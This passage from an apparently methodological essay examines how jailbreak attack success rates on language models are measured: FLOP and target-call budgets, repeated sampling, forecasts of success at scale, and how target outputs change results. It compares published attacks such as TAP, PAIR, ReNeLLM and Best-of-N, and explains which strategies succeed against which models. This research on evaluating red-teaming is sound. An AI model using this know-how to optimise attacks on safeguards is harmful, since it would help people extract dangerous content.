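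A supporter of equal computing could reply that an attacker who runs the larger model on rented chips does pay for every operation. But a developer could then double a model's measured robustness by making it do twice as much useless arithmetic, without changing any of its answers. Boreiko and colleagues had a similar worry when choosing how to measure whether a jailbreak looks like natural text. They preferred a simple table of word sequences to a check by a language model, partly because the language model might make attacks need more computing and so make a defence look stronger than it is.

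It makes sense to compare attacks on the same model at equal FLOPs, because the target takes the same compute to run in both cases. Comparisons between models of different sizes should report the number of steps alongside the FLOPs.

### What the total leaves out

Even on a single model, a FLOP total depends on what one chooses to count. The formula that Ehghaghi and colleagues use for templates includes the compute the target uses to generate its response but not to process the prompt. This omission matters little for a one-line request, but it understates the compute used by attacks that wrap the request in a long text.

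Stored computation can even change which attack is best. An attacker who tries many variations of a request can draw one response to each variation or several. A further response to the same variation usually adds less than a response to a new one, because a model that has refused a prompt once is likely to refuse it again. If every response costs the same, the attacker should therefore draw only one per variation. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) works out what happens when the model can store its reading of a prompt and reuse it. With N variations and M responses to each, the cost is

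N × (r + M),

where r is the cost of reading the prompt, measured in responses. For the success rates in that study, the best M is 1.3 when r is 0.1, rises to 4.3 when reading costs as much as a response, and reaches 9.1 when it costs four times as much. The cheapest strategy in FLOPs thus depends on the length of the prompt and on a software setting.

More compute doesn't have to mean more attempts. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) studies an attack that uses very long inputs, and defines the compute budget as the number of tokens the target processes. The best input length was 1,000 tokens with a budget of 10,000, and 10,000 tokens with a budget of 50,000. The attacker with five times the budget therefore did best with about half as many attempts. This budget excludes computation by any other model, so it isn't comparable with totals that include an attacker model and a judge, even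 though both are called compute.

FLOPs also don't measure how good an attacker model is. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models and found that success depends on how capable the attacker is relative to the target. Two attacker models with 7 billion parameters use the same number of FLOPs per token even if one is much better at persuasion. The better one may be more skilled because it was trained for longer, but the FLOP total doesn't include training. Ehghaghi and colleagues used a single attacker model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so their figures for the rewriting attack could be quite different with another model of the same size.

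Attackers can also move the most compute-intensive part of the work to a smaller model. Ehghaghi and colleagues took inputs that the gradient attack had found on a small model and tried them on Qwen3-8B. The ASR was 15% on HarmBench and 6% on JailbreakBench, and it levelled off after the first few steps. It is uncertain how much compute an attacker saves this way, because the small model is Qwen2.5-0.5B in the results but the 8-billion-parameter Tulu3 DPO model, which needs 16 times as much compute per token, in the description of the method. When the target is a closed commercial model, outsiders can't count its FLOPs at all.

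### Why studies that count FLOPs disagree

Studies that measure compute in FLOPs disagree about which kinds of attack are better, which suggests that FLOPs are not a sufficient common scale. Boreiko and colleagues found that attacks based on optimisation, which search for an effective string of tokens, clearly outperformed attacks in which a language model writes the prompts. However, *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) found that prompting tends to use compute more efficiently than optimisation.

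Boreiko and colleagues compared how often attacks succeeded under a limit on how unnatural the resulting text could be, and adapted the attacks to that limit. *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, the 2024 version of their study, set a second formal limit on total FLOPs, whereas the 2025 version reports FLOPs alongside the success rates. Wang and colleagues instead fitted a curve to each attack's progress and compared how quickly success rose with compute.

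An attack can win one of these comparisons and lose the other. The curves that Wang and colleagues fitted rise quickly at first and then level off. A simple curve of this kind is

success = a × (1 − e^(−C/c)),

where C is the compute, a is the ceiling and c sets how much compute it takes to approach it. Suppose that prompting has a ceiling of 60% and c = 1, while optimisation has a ceiling of 90% and c = 10. (These numbers are invented.) With 2 units of compute, prompting succeeds 52% of the time and optimisation 16%. With 30 units, prompting is stuck at 60% and optimisation has reached 86%. A study of efficiency would favour prompting, and a study of final success rates would favour optimisation.

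This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues class prompting attacks as highly successful as well as efficient. When they started both kinds of attack from the same state, rewriting by a language model improved the prompt more effectively. The limit on unnatural text doesn't obviously explain the disagreement either. It should hurt optimisation, which tends to produce gibberish, yet optimisation did better in the study that imposed the limit. Differences in the target models, the attacker models and the definition of success may all contribute. Wang and colleagues track a success score, which doesn't necessarily rise and fall with the share of goals achieved.

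According to *Fair ASR*, Wang and colleagues count the same kinds of compute as Ehghaghi and colleagues, including the judge, so accounting is less likely to explain the difference in their case than it might seem. Boreiko and colleagues also include the judge where an attack needs it. None of these totals includes the work that went into an attack's starting point, and attacks differ greatly in how much of that work they use.

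Ehghaghi and colleagues agree with Wang and colleagues, because wherever either of their two prompting attacks reached 50% risk, it did so with less compute than the gradient attack. But they stopped every attack after ten steps. On an 8-billion-parameter model, ten steps of the gradient attack use at most about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs by the paper's own formula, which is less than 1% of the 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs that *Claudini* allowed for each attack on OpenAI's safeguard. The result therefore covers only the very beginning of the gradient attack's curve, where one would expect the attack to do worst.

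The ten-step limit also means that the attacks are rarely compared at equal compute. On Qwen2.5-7B, ten template steps use roughly 90 to 115 TFLOPs, enough for at most one or two steps of the gradient attack. The study doesn't show how many requests templates would have broken with the 400 TFLOPs that the gradient attack needed. Measuring that would require running the template attack until it had used as much compute as the gradient attack.

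*Jailbreaking the Matrix* (2026) does something close to this. It presents a white-box attack that intervenes inside the model, and counts all the internal passes the attack requires. For each input, it then lets the competing prompting attacks generate as many responses as they can with the same number of FLOPs. The white-box attack matched or beat them, especially when the target had additional defences, which is the opposite of what Wang and colleagues found for optimisation. However, equal compute is fair only if each attack can use it effectively, and the prompting attacks may not have been able to. If their extra responses were repeated draws from the same prompt, they were less useful than new prompts would have been, for the reason that *Escaping Alignment* gives.

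### The look-up table problem

Ready-made jailbreaks are the hardest case for FLOP counting because, as Boreiko and colleagues admit, they require zero FLOPs. An attacker with a look-up table of them would beat every search method on this scale without searching.

The same problem arises in less extreme cases. A template is a small look-up table that people filled in by hand, and a search that begins from a prepared prompt takes its starting point from such a table. If that search is classed as optimisation, a comparison credits optimisation with the prompt writer's ingenuity. The template attack in the study by Ehghaghi and colleagues consists entirely of prepared material. It used the least compute of any attack on every model they attacked directly, but its total counts only the target's responses and the judge.

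Evidence in *Fair ASR* suggests that developers do not block published templates quickly enough to make the table worthless. The paper tested three published sets of five to eight templates on five models, including GPT-4o and two of OpenAI's open models. One set succeeded on only 24.1% of HarmBench requests on average, but the other two succeeded on 88.5% and 90.7%. A safeguard model judged the responses and may have accepted some that would be of little use to an attacker. Even so, these two sets, both old and freely available, did better on average than most of the automated attacks in the study, with at most eight responses per request against a limit of 100.

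For someone who already has the templates, the low FLOP count is correct, because the next attack takes almost no compute. But the count doesn't measure how hard the defence was to break in the first place, or how good the attack is at searching. If a search takes 500 TFLOPs and its result works on other requests too, the compute everyone else needs falls to that of a single response as soon as somebody posts the result online, though the model hasn't changed.

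## The view that access to the target should be equal

An attacker who copies a jailbreak from a website needs almost no compute but still has to send it to the target model. *Fair ASR* therefore compares attacks at an equal number of target calls. The method covers only black-box attacks.

### The case for counting calls

The researchers give three reasons for using calls. First, every black-box attack has to call the target, but only some also use an attacker model or gradients. Second, providers cap how many calls a customer can make, and may warn, restrict or suspend an account that keeps sending harmful requests. Third, people outside the provider can count the calls to a closed model but not the FLOPs it uses.

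I find the point about rationing the strongest. A FLOP total adds work on the attacker's own computer to work on the provider's. Two attacks can have the same total even if one sends the provider 5 requests and the other sends 500. The second gives the provider 100 times as many chances to notice it.

Under the counting rules, every response counts as a call, including refusals, blocked responses and each response in a batch. So do responses that an attack collects while warming up, since otherwise it could learn about the target for free. An attack stops at its first success on a request or after B calls. The two main measures are

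ASR@B = (requests with a success within B calls) ÷ (all requests)

average target calls = (calls used on all requests) ÷ (all requests)

If the attack fails on a request, that request counts as B calls in the average. Suppose an attack is tried on four requests with a limit of ten calls per request (B = 10). It succeeds on the first three at calls 1, 3 and 8, and fails on the fourth. ASR@5 is 50%, ASR@10 is 75%, and the average is (1 + 3 + 8 + 10) ÷ 4 = 5.5 calls.

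The average equals B minus the sum of ASR@1 up to ASR@(B − 1), which is the area above the curve of ASR@B against B. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses the area below a similar curve to distinguish attacks that reach the same final rate at different speeds. Neither area shows where two curves cross.

### Eleven attacks with the same limit

*Fair ASR* ran 11 published attacks on five models: two sizes of Llama 3.1, two of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, and GPT-4o. Three of the attacks use a fixed set of templates, seven use an attacker model to write or revise prompts, and one, Best-of-N, sends random variations of a request until one works. The limit was 100 calls per request, and the safeguard model Llama Guard 4 judged the responses.

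The call limit changed which attack looked best. On Llama-3.1-8B, using the 200 HarmBench requests, TAP, which uses an attacker model, had a success rate of 60.5% after 5 calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. After 100 calls, TAP reached 91.5% and Best-of-N reached 96.0%. The table gives success rates for some of the attacks on the 100 JailbreakBench requests, averaged over all five models.

| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
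|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 92.4% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% | 24.4% | 33.4% | 55.0% | 77.2% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |

Of the eight attacks that don't use fixed templates, ReNeLLM was the best at every limit on calls, but the order of the others changed with the limit. PAIR ranked last with one call, third with five and sixth with 100. Researchers introducing a successor to PAIR could make PAIR look strong or weak just by choosing the limit.

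On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP leads Best-of-N by 121 requests to 87 at 5 calls, which chance is very unlikely to explain. Best-of-N leads by only 192 to 183 at 100 calls, so that part of the reversal is less certain. The researchers estimated uncertainty by resampling the requests, and warn that this leaves out the variation between runs of the same attack. When they repeated the study with a different attacker model, Best-of-N's published rate on the smaller gpt-oss model fell from 92.0% to 85.5%, even though Best-of-N doesn't use an attacker model. This gives an idea of how large that variation is.

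Best-of-N also does not win on every target with 100 calls. On HarmBench it beat TAP by 34 and 48.5 points on the two gpt-oss models, but lost by 30.5 points on GPT-4o. The finding that rankings depend on the call limit is well supported, but whether Best-of-N overtakes TAP also depends on the target.

The budgets may not have been quite equal either, because some runs in the repeated study may have ended before they used all their calls. TAP failed on 29% of requests to GPT-4o. With a limit of 100 calls, those failures alone should bring its average to at least 29 calls, but the published average is 18.1. Another attack succeeded on 3% of requests to the larger gpt-oss model with an average of 61.4 calls, when the definition requires at least 97. The figures from the main study don't have this problem.

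### Target calls and attacker-model calls

An attack can often use fewer target calls by doing more work on the attacker's side, so the researchers counted calls to the attacker model separately. For each attack on Llama-3.1-8B, the table shows the smallest limit on target calls at which the attack reached a given success rate on JailbreakBench, and the average number of attacker calls at that limit.

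| Attack | Target calls for 60% | Attacker calls | Target calls for 90% | Attacker calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 | 17.5 | 4 | 30.3 |
| TAP | 8 | 16.6 | 89 | 58.5 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 11 | 7.5 | 82 | 20.0 |
| PAIR | 13 | 7.1 | not reached | – |

ReNeLLM needs few target calls because it uses many attacker calls on drafts before it sends anything to the target. PAIR uses fewer attacker calls but more target calls. At 60%, none of the four attacks beats another on both attacker calls and target calls. At 90%, TAP needs more of both than either ReNeLLM or Rainbow Teaming, so an attacker would have no reason to choose it.

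Which attack uses fewer resources overall depends on how much an attacker call uses relative to a target call. PAIR makes about one attacker call per target call, so its average at 60% is probably about seven of each. (The 13 in the table is a limit, and most successes come earlier.) If an attacker call is equivalent to *a* target calls, ReNeLLM's total is 1 + 17.5*a* target calls and PAIR's is about 7.1 + 7.1*a*. ReNeLLM's total is lower when *a* is below roughly 0.6.

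In this experiment the attacker model had 7 billion parameters and the target 8 billion, so a call to either takes a similar amount of computing if the texts are equally long. PAIR would therefore need less computing than ReNeLLM, even though ReNeLLM needs far fewer target calls. Against a large commercial model, an attacker call would take much less computing than a target call, so ReNeLLM would probably need less computing overall as well as fewer target calls. The count of attacker calls also leaves out a separate model that checks ReNeLLM's drafts, so it understates the computing ReNeLLM needs.

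The trade-off isn't always this steep. On Llama-3.1-70B, with a different attacker model and different requests, ReNeLLM reached 60% with one target call and 3.83 attacker calls. PAIR needed a limit of seven target calls to reach that rate and made 3.79 attacker calls, so it saved almost no attacker calls.

Call counts, like FLOPs, don't measure the attacker model's skill. When the researchers replaced one 7-billion-parameter attacker model with another of the same size, AutoDAN's average success rate on HarmBench rose from 27.7% to 49.0%. The success rates of the other six attacks that use an attacker model changed by at most 5.1 percentage points.

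### What repeated attempts do to a success rate

Suppose each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If p is 1%, the formula gives 1% for one attempt, 9.6% for 10, 63% for 100 and 98% for 392. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the rate rises even though no single attempt has become more effective. They also note that the formula may not hold for an attack that learns from its failures, since its later attempts may be better than its earlier ones.

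Requests differ in how easily they succeed, so putting the average success rate of one attempt into the formula can give the wrong result. Consider two invented defences that both have an ASR of 10% with one attempt. Under the uniform defence, p is 10% for every request. Under the uneven defence, p is 91% for a tenth of the requests and 1% for the rest.

| Attempts per request | Uniform defence | Uneven defence |
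|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 19% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 67% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With the uneven defence, most early successes come from the same few requests, and further attempts on those requests don't raise ASR@K. For a given average p, ASR@K is highest when p is the same for every request. Putting the average into the formula therefore overstates ASR@K whenever p differs between requests and K is more than one.

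The spread can also reverse a ranking. If p were 5% for every request under the uniform defence, attacks on it would succeed half as often as on the uneven one with one attempt (5% against 10%), but about twice as often with ten (40% against 19%). The ranking of two attacks on one model can reverse in the same way. An attack that almost always works on a few requests will have the higher success rate when attempts are few, but one that occasionally works on every request will overtake it as attempts increase.

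Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect of spread in an experiment on two Llama 2 models. They varied the settings that control randomness, including temperature, and drew 49 responses per request under each setting. The one-response success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose much more. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on a single try, but others went from almost no chance of success to a small one, which was enough to produce a success within 49 tries.

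A developer's own report can show the same gap between success rates per attempt and per request. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives two rates for an automated attack tool called Shade: the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which any attempt did. For cyberattacks, influence operations and several other areas, attempts rarely succeeded, but at least one did in most scenarios. The report uses "attack success rate" for the share of attempts, so a reader who compared it with an ordinary ASR would greatly underestimate the model's vulnerability to a persistent attacker.

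More attempts bring smaller gains once the easy requests have succeeded. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that TAP's first step produced 247 of its 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1. The gain per step had fallen sharply by the third step. Stopping after one step would have missed nearly half of the successes, and a very large budget might have added few more.

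Allowing more attempts per request also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly marks 0.5% of its responses as harmful. If those errors are independent, the measured ASR is 0.5% with one response per request and 39% with 100. Real errors tend to cluster on particular requests, which would make the increase smaller. Still, a judge that is accurate enough for a single-attempt test may be far too lenient when each request gets 100 attempts.

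### 392 attempts against one

Chouldechova and colleagues take their main example from a study by Huang and colleagues, who compared two attacks on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The new attack, which changed only the text-generation settings, had an ASR of 89%, compared with 31% for the older, gradient-based attack. Huang and colleagues concluded that the new attack was more effective.

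Huang and colleagues drew far more responses per request for the new attack than for the gradient attack. For the new attack, they drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model chose the best one for the judge. For the gradient attack, they ran 500 steps of search and then drew a single response. If every response to every request were equally likely to succeed, a success rate of 0.56% per response would give an 89% chance of at least one success in 392. The new attack could therefore have produced the higher figure even with a much lower success rate per response.

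This doesn't show that the gradient attack was better. Its success rate was 31% with one response per request, and could be almost any higher rate with 392, depending on how its chance of success varied between requests. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest testing 392 of the 500 candidate inputs from the gradient attack's search. That would equalise the number of calls to the target, though the gradient attack would still use much more computing to find its candidates.

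The same problem affects comparisons between an attack and no attack. Chu and colleagues gave each of 17 jailbreaks about 50 tries per request, but they sent the unchanged request, their baseline, only once. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the baseline on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with 50 responses per request at a high temperature of 2.0. The baseline's ASR was then 83%, up from 31%. The best jailbreak in Chu and colleagues' evaluation had an ASR of 88%, and most of the others were below 60%.

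So most of those jailbreaks may have been less effective than asking the same question 50 times. The comparison is only approximate, because Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge, and a temperature of 2.0 can produce a lot of nonsense. Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8, and an informal check by hand put the ASR at about 42%, compared with the judge's 50%. Even at these lower rates, repeated plain requests are a baseline that a new attack ought to beat with the same number of calls.

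### Predicting many attempts from few

Running 1,000 attempts on every request takes a lot of compute, so several groups have tried to predict the result from a smaller test. The obvious method, estimating p for each request from the small test and applying the formula above, fails on requests that never succeed in that test. Their estimated p is zero, so their predicted success rate is zero however many attempts the attacker makes.

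Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead estimate how p varies across all requests. They assume that it follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. When N is large, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts then falls in proportion to N^(−α). If n is the number of attempts in the small test, the forecast is

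ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n ÷ N)^α.

Suppose an attack has broken 60% of requests after 100 attempts. If α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or 80%. If α is 0.6, it is 90%. A low α means that many requests have a p close to zero, so progress is slow. (One passage in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the formulas are clear.)

Feng and colleagues tested the forecast with three attacks, two models and two judges. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. Half of the 12 cases were easy to predict because the true rate was above 97%. On the other six, the forecast was still more accurate, with an average error of 2.5 points compared with 17.3, by my calculation from their results. Its largest error was 6 points, when it predicted 82.5% and the true rate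 was 88.6%.

In these experiments, random changes to the text of a request did worse against GPT-4.1-mini than a trained attacker model when each had one attempt, but better when each had 15. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had a success rate of 93% and the attacker model 75%, according to one of the judges.

A tenfold extrapolation is fairly modest. *Escaping Alignment* tests a hundredfold one, from 100 attempts to 10,000, on two Qwen models. The Beta forecast of the share of requests still unbroken was typically wrong by a factor of 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on the other. A five-parameter forecast, which assumes a different distribution of p, was wrong by a factor of about 1.2. A plain power law, in which the unbroken share falls by the same factor with each tenfold increase in attempts, was wrong by a factor of 20 in the worst case.

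Such an error matters more when more requests remain unbroken. Doubling the unbroken share lowers the ASR from 99.9% to 99.8% if the true share is 0.1%, but from 90% to 80% if it is 10%. Stricter judging raises the unbroken share. Under stricter labels, up to 43 of the 400 requests remained unbroken after all 10,000 attempts.

The two judges in that study disagreed so much that the choice of judge could matter more than the choice of forecast. One flagged 4.4% of the responses as unsafe, and the other flagged 0.3% of the same responses. In a blind check, a human agreed with 79% of the strict judge's flags but only 14% of the lenient judge's, so even an accurate forecast of the lenient judge's verdicts would be a poor forecast of harm.

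There is also a dispute about the shape of the curve. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that the unbroken share after k attempts falls roughly as

C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk),

where C, ν and μ are constants. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and progress is slow. If the attack gives even the safest request some minimum chance of success, μ is positive and the unbroken share soon falls exponentially. They found the slow pattern without an attack, and the fast one when they attacked weaker models such as Llama-3.2-3B. A stronger GPT model kept the slow pattern even under attack.

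The difference has a large effect on forecasts. Suppose 20% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and ν is 0.5. After 1,000 attempts, 6.3% are still unbroken if μ is 0, compared with 0.0008% if μ is 0.01.

*Escaping Alignment* offers a simpler explanation for the exponential fall. In a set of 400 requests, only the hardest is likely to remain unbroken after enough attempts. From then on, the curve is (1 − p)^K for that request, which is exponential for any model. In the study's data, the curve became exponential later when the set of requests was larger, as this explanation predicts.

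I think the explanation is probably right for many published curves, because the arithmetic applies to any finite set in which every request can be broken. It doesn't refute Halder and colleagues, though, because the study tested random noise rather than the optimised attacks they used. A strong attack could give every possible request a minimum chance of success, and a few hundred requests are too few to show whether it does.

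All these forecasts are least reliable for requests with no successes. If 100 attempts fail, p could still be as high as 3% (the usual 95% bound), in which case at least one of 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. It could also be 0.01%, which gives a 10% chance of a success in 1,000 attempts, or exactly zero. A record of 100 failures is consistent with all three values, so the forecast depends on the distribution assumed for p.

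Feng and colleagues describe a version of their model in which a fixed share of requests can never be broken, so the ASR levels off below 100%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) uses such a version for its own attack because a single Beta distribution couldn't fit the results. Some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, while many others failed on all 100 attempts.

A developer with access to the model can measure small probabilities more directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that draws responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and weights each one by how likely the original model would be to produce it. The method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses, and matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. It estimates p for one input, so it doesn't show what an attacker could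 achieve by changing the input.

On this evidence, I would trust a tenfold forecast for an attack that makes independent attempts, if the attack succeeded on most of the requests in the small test. I would treat a hundredfold forecast as a rough guide. These methods don't suit attacks such as TAP or PAIR, which revise their prompts after each failure.

### What a count of calls leaves out

Calls can vary greatly in length. One attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested puts 20 example exchanges before the request, and it uses one target call, just as a one-line question does. An attacker with a limit on calls but not on length could put much more text into each one. Commercial providers usually charge by the token, so the same number of calls can cost very different amounts. *Fair ASR* acknowledges that it doesn't measure tokens or price. It also doesn't test attacks that unfold over a conversation,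 in which each turn would use a call but also build on the turns before it.

Counting calls also leaves out the work of writing templates. The set of templates that averaged 90.7% in the main tests succeeded on only 33% of requests to GPT-5 and 11% each to Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers tested these three newer models with JailbreakBench and a stricter judge, and the change of judge may account for part of the drop. But if old templates do stop working, someone has to write new ones, and the number of calls doesn't measure how long that takes.

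The other attacks also ranked differently on the three newer models. With a limit of 20 calls, TAP succeeded more often than ReNeLLM on GPT-5 (50% to 31%) but less often on Gemini 3.1 Pro (12% to 54%). Best-of-N, which did well on older models with 100 calls, succeeded on 2% to 12% of requests. Equal access makes the comparison on each model fairer, but a ranking from one model may not hold on another.

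The most serious objection is that attackers with the weights can run the model on their own machines, where no provider limits their calls or suspends their accounts. Four of the five models in the main *Fair ASR* tests are open, so the argument from rationing applies to those four only when an attacker uses a copy that someone else hosts.

Counting target calls also greatly understates the work of a white-box attack. Nguyen and colleagues ran a gradient attack for 250 steps with 512 candidates per step, then generated one response for each request. The attack scored up to 128,000 candidate inputs for one target call, so FLOPs are the better unit for this kind of attack.

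Even a closed model's call limit doesn't restrict an attacker who searches for inputs on an open model. Fewer of those inputs may work on the closed model, but an attacker who can run a long search may accept that loss, since each finished input uses only one call to the model the provider monitors.

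## The view that success must mean the same thing

Equal budgets make a comparison fair only if both attacks have the same goal. Forcing a model to print one word is a different task from getting it to explain how to commit a crime, and no limit on FLOPs or calls corrects for the difference. Chouldechova and colleagues put this problem first, and they base their argument on measurement theory, which social scientists use to quantify vague concepts such as toxicity or democracy.

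### What a rate estimates

If a new jailbreak succeeds on 65% of goals and an older one on 40%, the new one did better on those goals. Anyone who calls it the better jailbreak is also making a claim about other goals and about what makes a jailbreak good.

Chouldechova and colleagues compare this with a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. Doctors want to know what would happen to future patients, so they use the trial's survival rates to estimate the rates among all such patients. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the estimand. Whether the new treatment is better is a separate question, since it could have terrible side effects.

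An ASR is an estimate in the same way. Its estimand is the probability that an attack achieves a goal, which has a definite value only once researchers have fixed a threat model with three parts:

- the success criterion, which settles whether a response really counts as a success
- the distribution of goals, from which the goals in the test are a sample
- the conditions, such as what the attacker knows and can spend

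In the trial, the success criterion is survival for three years, the distribution is the patient population, and the conditions include the dose. Two ASRs can be compared if their estimands are comparable and each ASR validly measures its own estimand.

Equal compute and equal target calls are both proposals about the conditions. The framework requires researchers to state such limits but doesn't specify which to choose, so it is compatible with either proposal.

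A success criterion can be precise and still be useless. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting every response that contains the word "hibiscus" as unsafe, which would be easy to check but has nothing to do with safety. The goals also need to be chosen carefully. A model may seem weaker on adult content than on hate speech only because the adult-content requests were milder. The comparison would make more sense if both sets of requests came from real users, but it would then show how often the model misbehaves in practice, not how well it resists equally difficult requests.

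The framework allows procedures to differ. Someone measuring toxic speech in Canada needs one definition of toxicity but different tests for English and French. Likewise, researchers who want success to mean the same thing on two models may have to attack them in different ways.

### What different targets require

Attack studies use at least five kinds of target output, and success on each supports a different claim.

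| Target output | What counts as a success | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed word | That word appears | The attacker can redirect the output |
| An affirmative opening | The response starts with a few exact words of agreement | The model has started as if to comply |
| Ten random tokens | One exact, meaningless sequence | The search can control the output precisely |
| A full harmful answer | Any text that the judge accepts as harmful help | The model gives help that it was trained to refuse |
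| A benign verdict with no reasoning before it | One exact sequence, including the marks that separate reasoning from verdict | The message gets past the safeguard model |

A full harmful answer can be easier to get than a shorter output, because many different answers would count and the attacker's chance of success is the sum of their probabilities. If 50 different openings would serve the attacker equally well and each has a probability of 1%, a test that accepts only one of them puts the attacker's chance at 1% instead of 50%.

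Success rates on the two targets in *Claudini*, a verdict without reasoning and a single word, therefore estimate different quantities. This would be true even if the target texts were equally long, because letting a dangerous message through and obeying a stranger's instruction are different failures. A common criterion would have to be something like the harm done in a particular product, which neither test measured.

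### What length does to a success rate

For exact texts, the effect of length is easy to calculate in a simple case. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, set out the standard formula. The probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the prompt and the tokens before it:

P(whole text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

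Suppose an attack gets each token right 95% of the time, independently of the others. It then succeeds on 60% of ten-token targets (0.95¹⁰) and 21% of thirty-token targets. Two defences with attack success rates of 95% and 60% could therefore be equally easy to control token by token, if the first was tested on one-token targets and the second on ten-token targets. To reach 95% on a ten-token target, the attack would have to get each token right 99.5% of the time.

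Real tokens aren't independent, because a model generates each one based on the earlier ones. Suppose the first token succeeds 60% of the time and each of the next nine succeeds 99.9% of the time once the earlier ones have succeeded. The ten-token target again succeeds about 60% of the time, but now nearly all the difficulty is in the first token, so cutting the target to one token would barely raise the success rate.

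*Semantic Router* (2025) provides some evidence for this pattern. It used altered images to make models that read both images and text produce chosen sentences, and the attack succeeded 83% of the time on average with ten-word targets. If every word were equally hard and independent, the rate for fifteen words would be about 76%, but it was 78% on one model and 83% on another. The paper suggests that once the first wrong token is out, the rest follow more easily. These were two of the more easily controlled models, so the comparison with the ten-word average is only suggestive.

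Longer target outputs are harder to force in some tests. *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024) found this when forcing models to output strings of digits, which offer few familiar patterns to complete. The results were too noisy to establish how difficulty increases with length, and the relation may not be linear.

The way the model picks its tokens also affects how often a forced output appears. Many studies have the model always pick the most probable token, so a forced token only has to be more probable than each alternative. Ten forced tokens with a probability of 60% each would then appear every time. If the model instead sampled tokens according to their probabilities, all ten would appear together only 0.6% of the time.

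### Equal length, unequal difficulty

Even one-token targets vary greatly in difficulty. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make a model continue a Wikipedia passage with a chosen token. The search succeeded 97% of the time when the chosen token was the one that really came next, and at least 85% of the time when it was among the 75 tokens to which the model gave the highest probability. When tokens were drawn evenly from the whole range of likelihood, the search succeeded only 46% of the time on Falcon-7B, an open model.

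A token's likelihood before the attack is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is to force. Among the evenly drawn tokens that the search could force, the unlikely ones did not need longer prompts than the likely ones.

It can be especially easy to make a model produce text it has memorised. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) searched for prompts shorter than the text they produced. On the small model Pythia-1.4B, it found them for nearly half of a set of famous quotations, but for none of 100 random strings of 3 to 17 tokens. It also found none for sentences from news articles written after the model was trained, so fluent English was not enough to make a text easy to produce. The news result may not hold for stronger models, since Cooper and colleagues found a short prompt that made Llama 2 13B produce a basketball player's remark from 2026,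 long after that model was trained.

An output can also be hard to force because it conflicts with a model's safety training. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) point out in *AdvPrefix* that most white-box jailbreaks try to force the same stock opening on every model, though Llama-3 rarely begins an answer that way. When they switched to a slightly shorter opening in Llama-3's usual style, the attack forced it more easily and got more harmful answers. They suspect that developers may have trained newer models against the stock opening, in which case a test that uses it mostly measures how well the developers prepared for that test.

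The surrounding text also affects the result. In one set of tasks in *PISmith* (2026), the user tells the model to give only the answer, which makes the model harder to redirect even though the defence is the same.

*Heads of Security* (2026) measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 5% for Meta-SecAlign-70B on InjecAgent, a collection of tasks in which a tool returns text with an injected instruction. The evaluation software from SecAlign's developers gives 0.5%. The two tests used different prompt formats, cases and scoring rules, and the developers' version also repeats the user's task after the injected text. In one test on an undefended Llama model, that reminder alone cut the ASR from 46% to 10%, so a reader could easily credit SecAlign's training with protection that came from the reminder.

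### Different targets on the same model

The cleanest evidence comes from studies that keep the model fixed and change only the output the attack aims for. Zhu and colleagues ran one gradient-based attack on four models, first targeting the stock opening and then an opening chosen for each model and request. They counted an attack as successful only if the model gave a complete and realistic harmful answer. The table shows the results on 50 requests, averaged over four runs, when the attack could add 40 tokens.

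| Model | Stock opening | Opening chosen for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 26.1% | 38.6% |
| Llama-3 8B | 16.4% | 69.7% |
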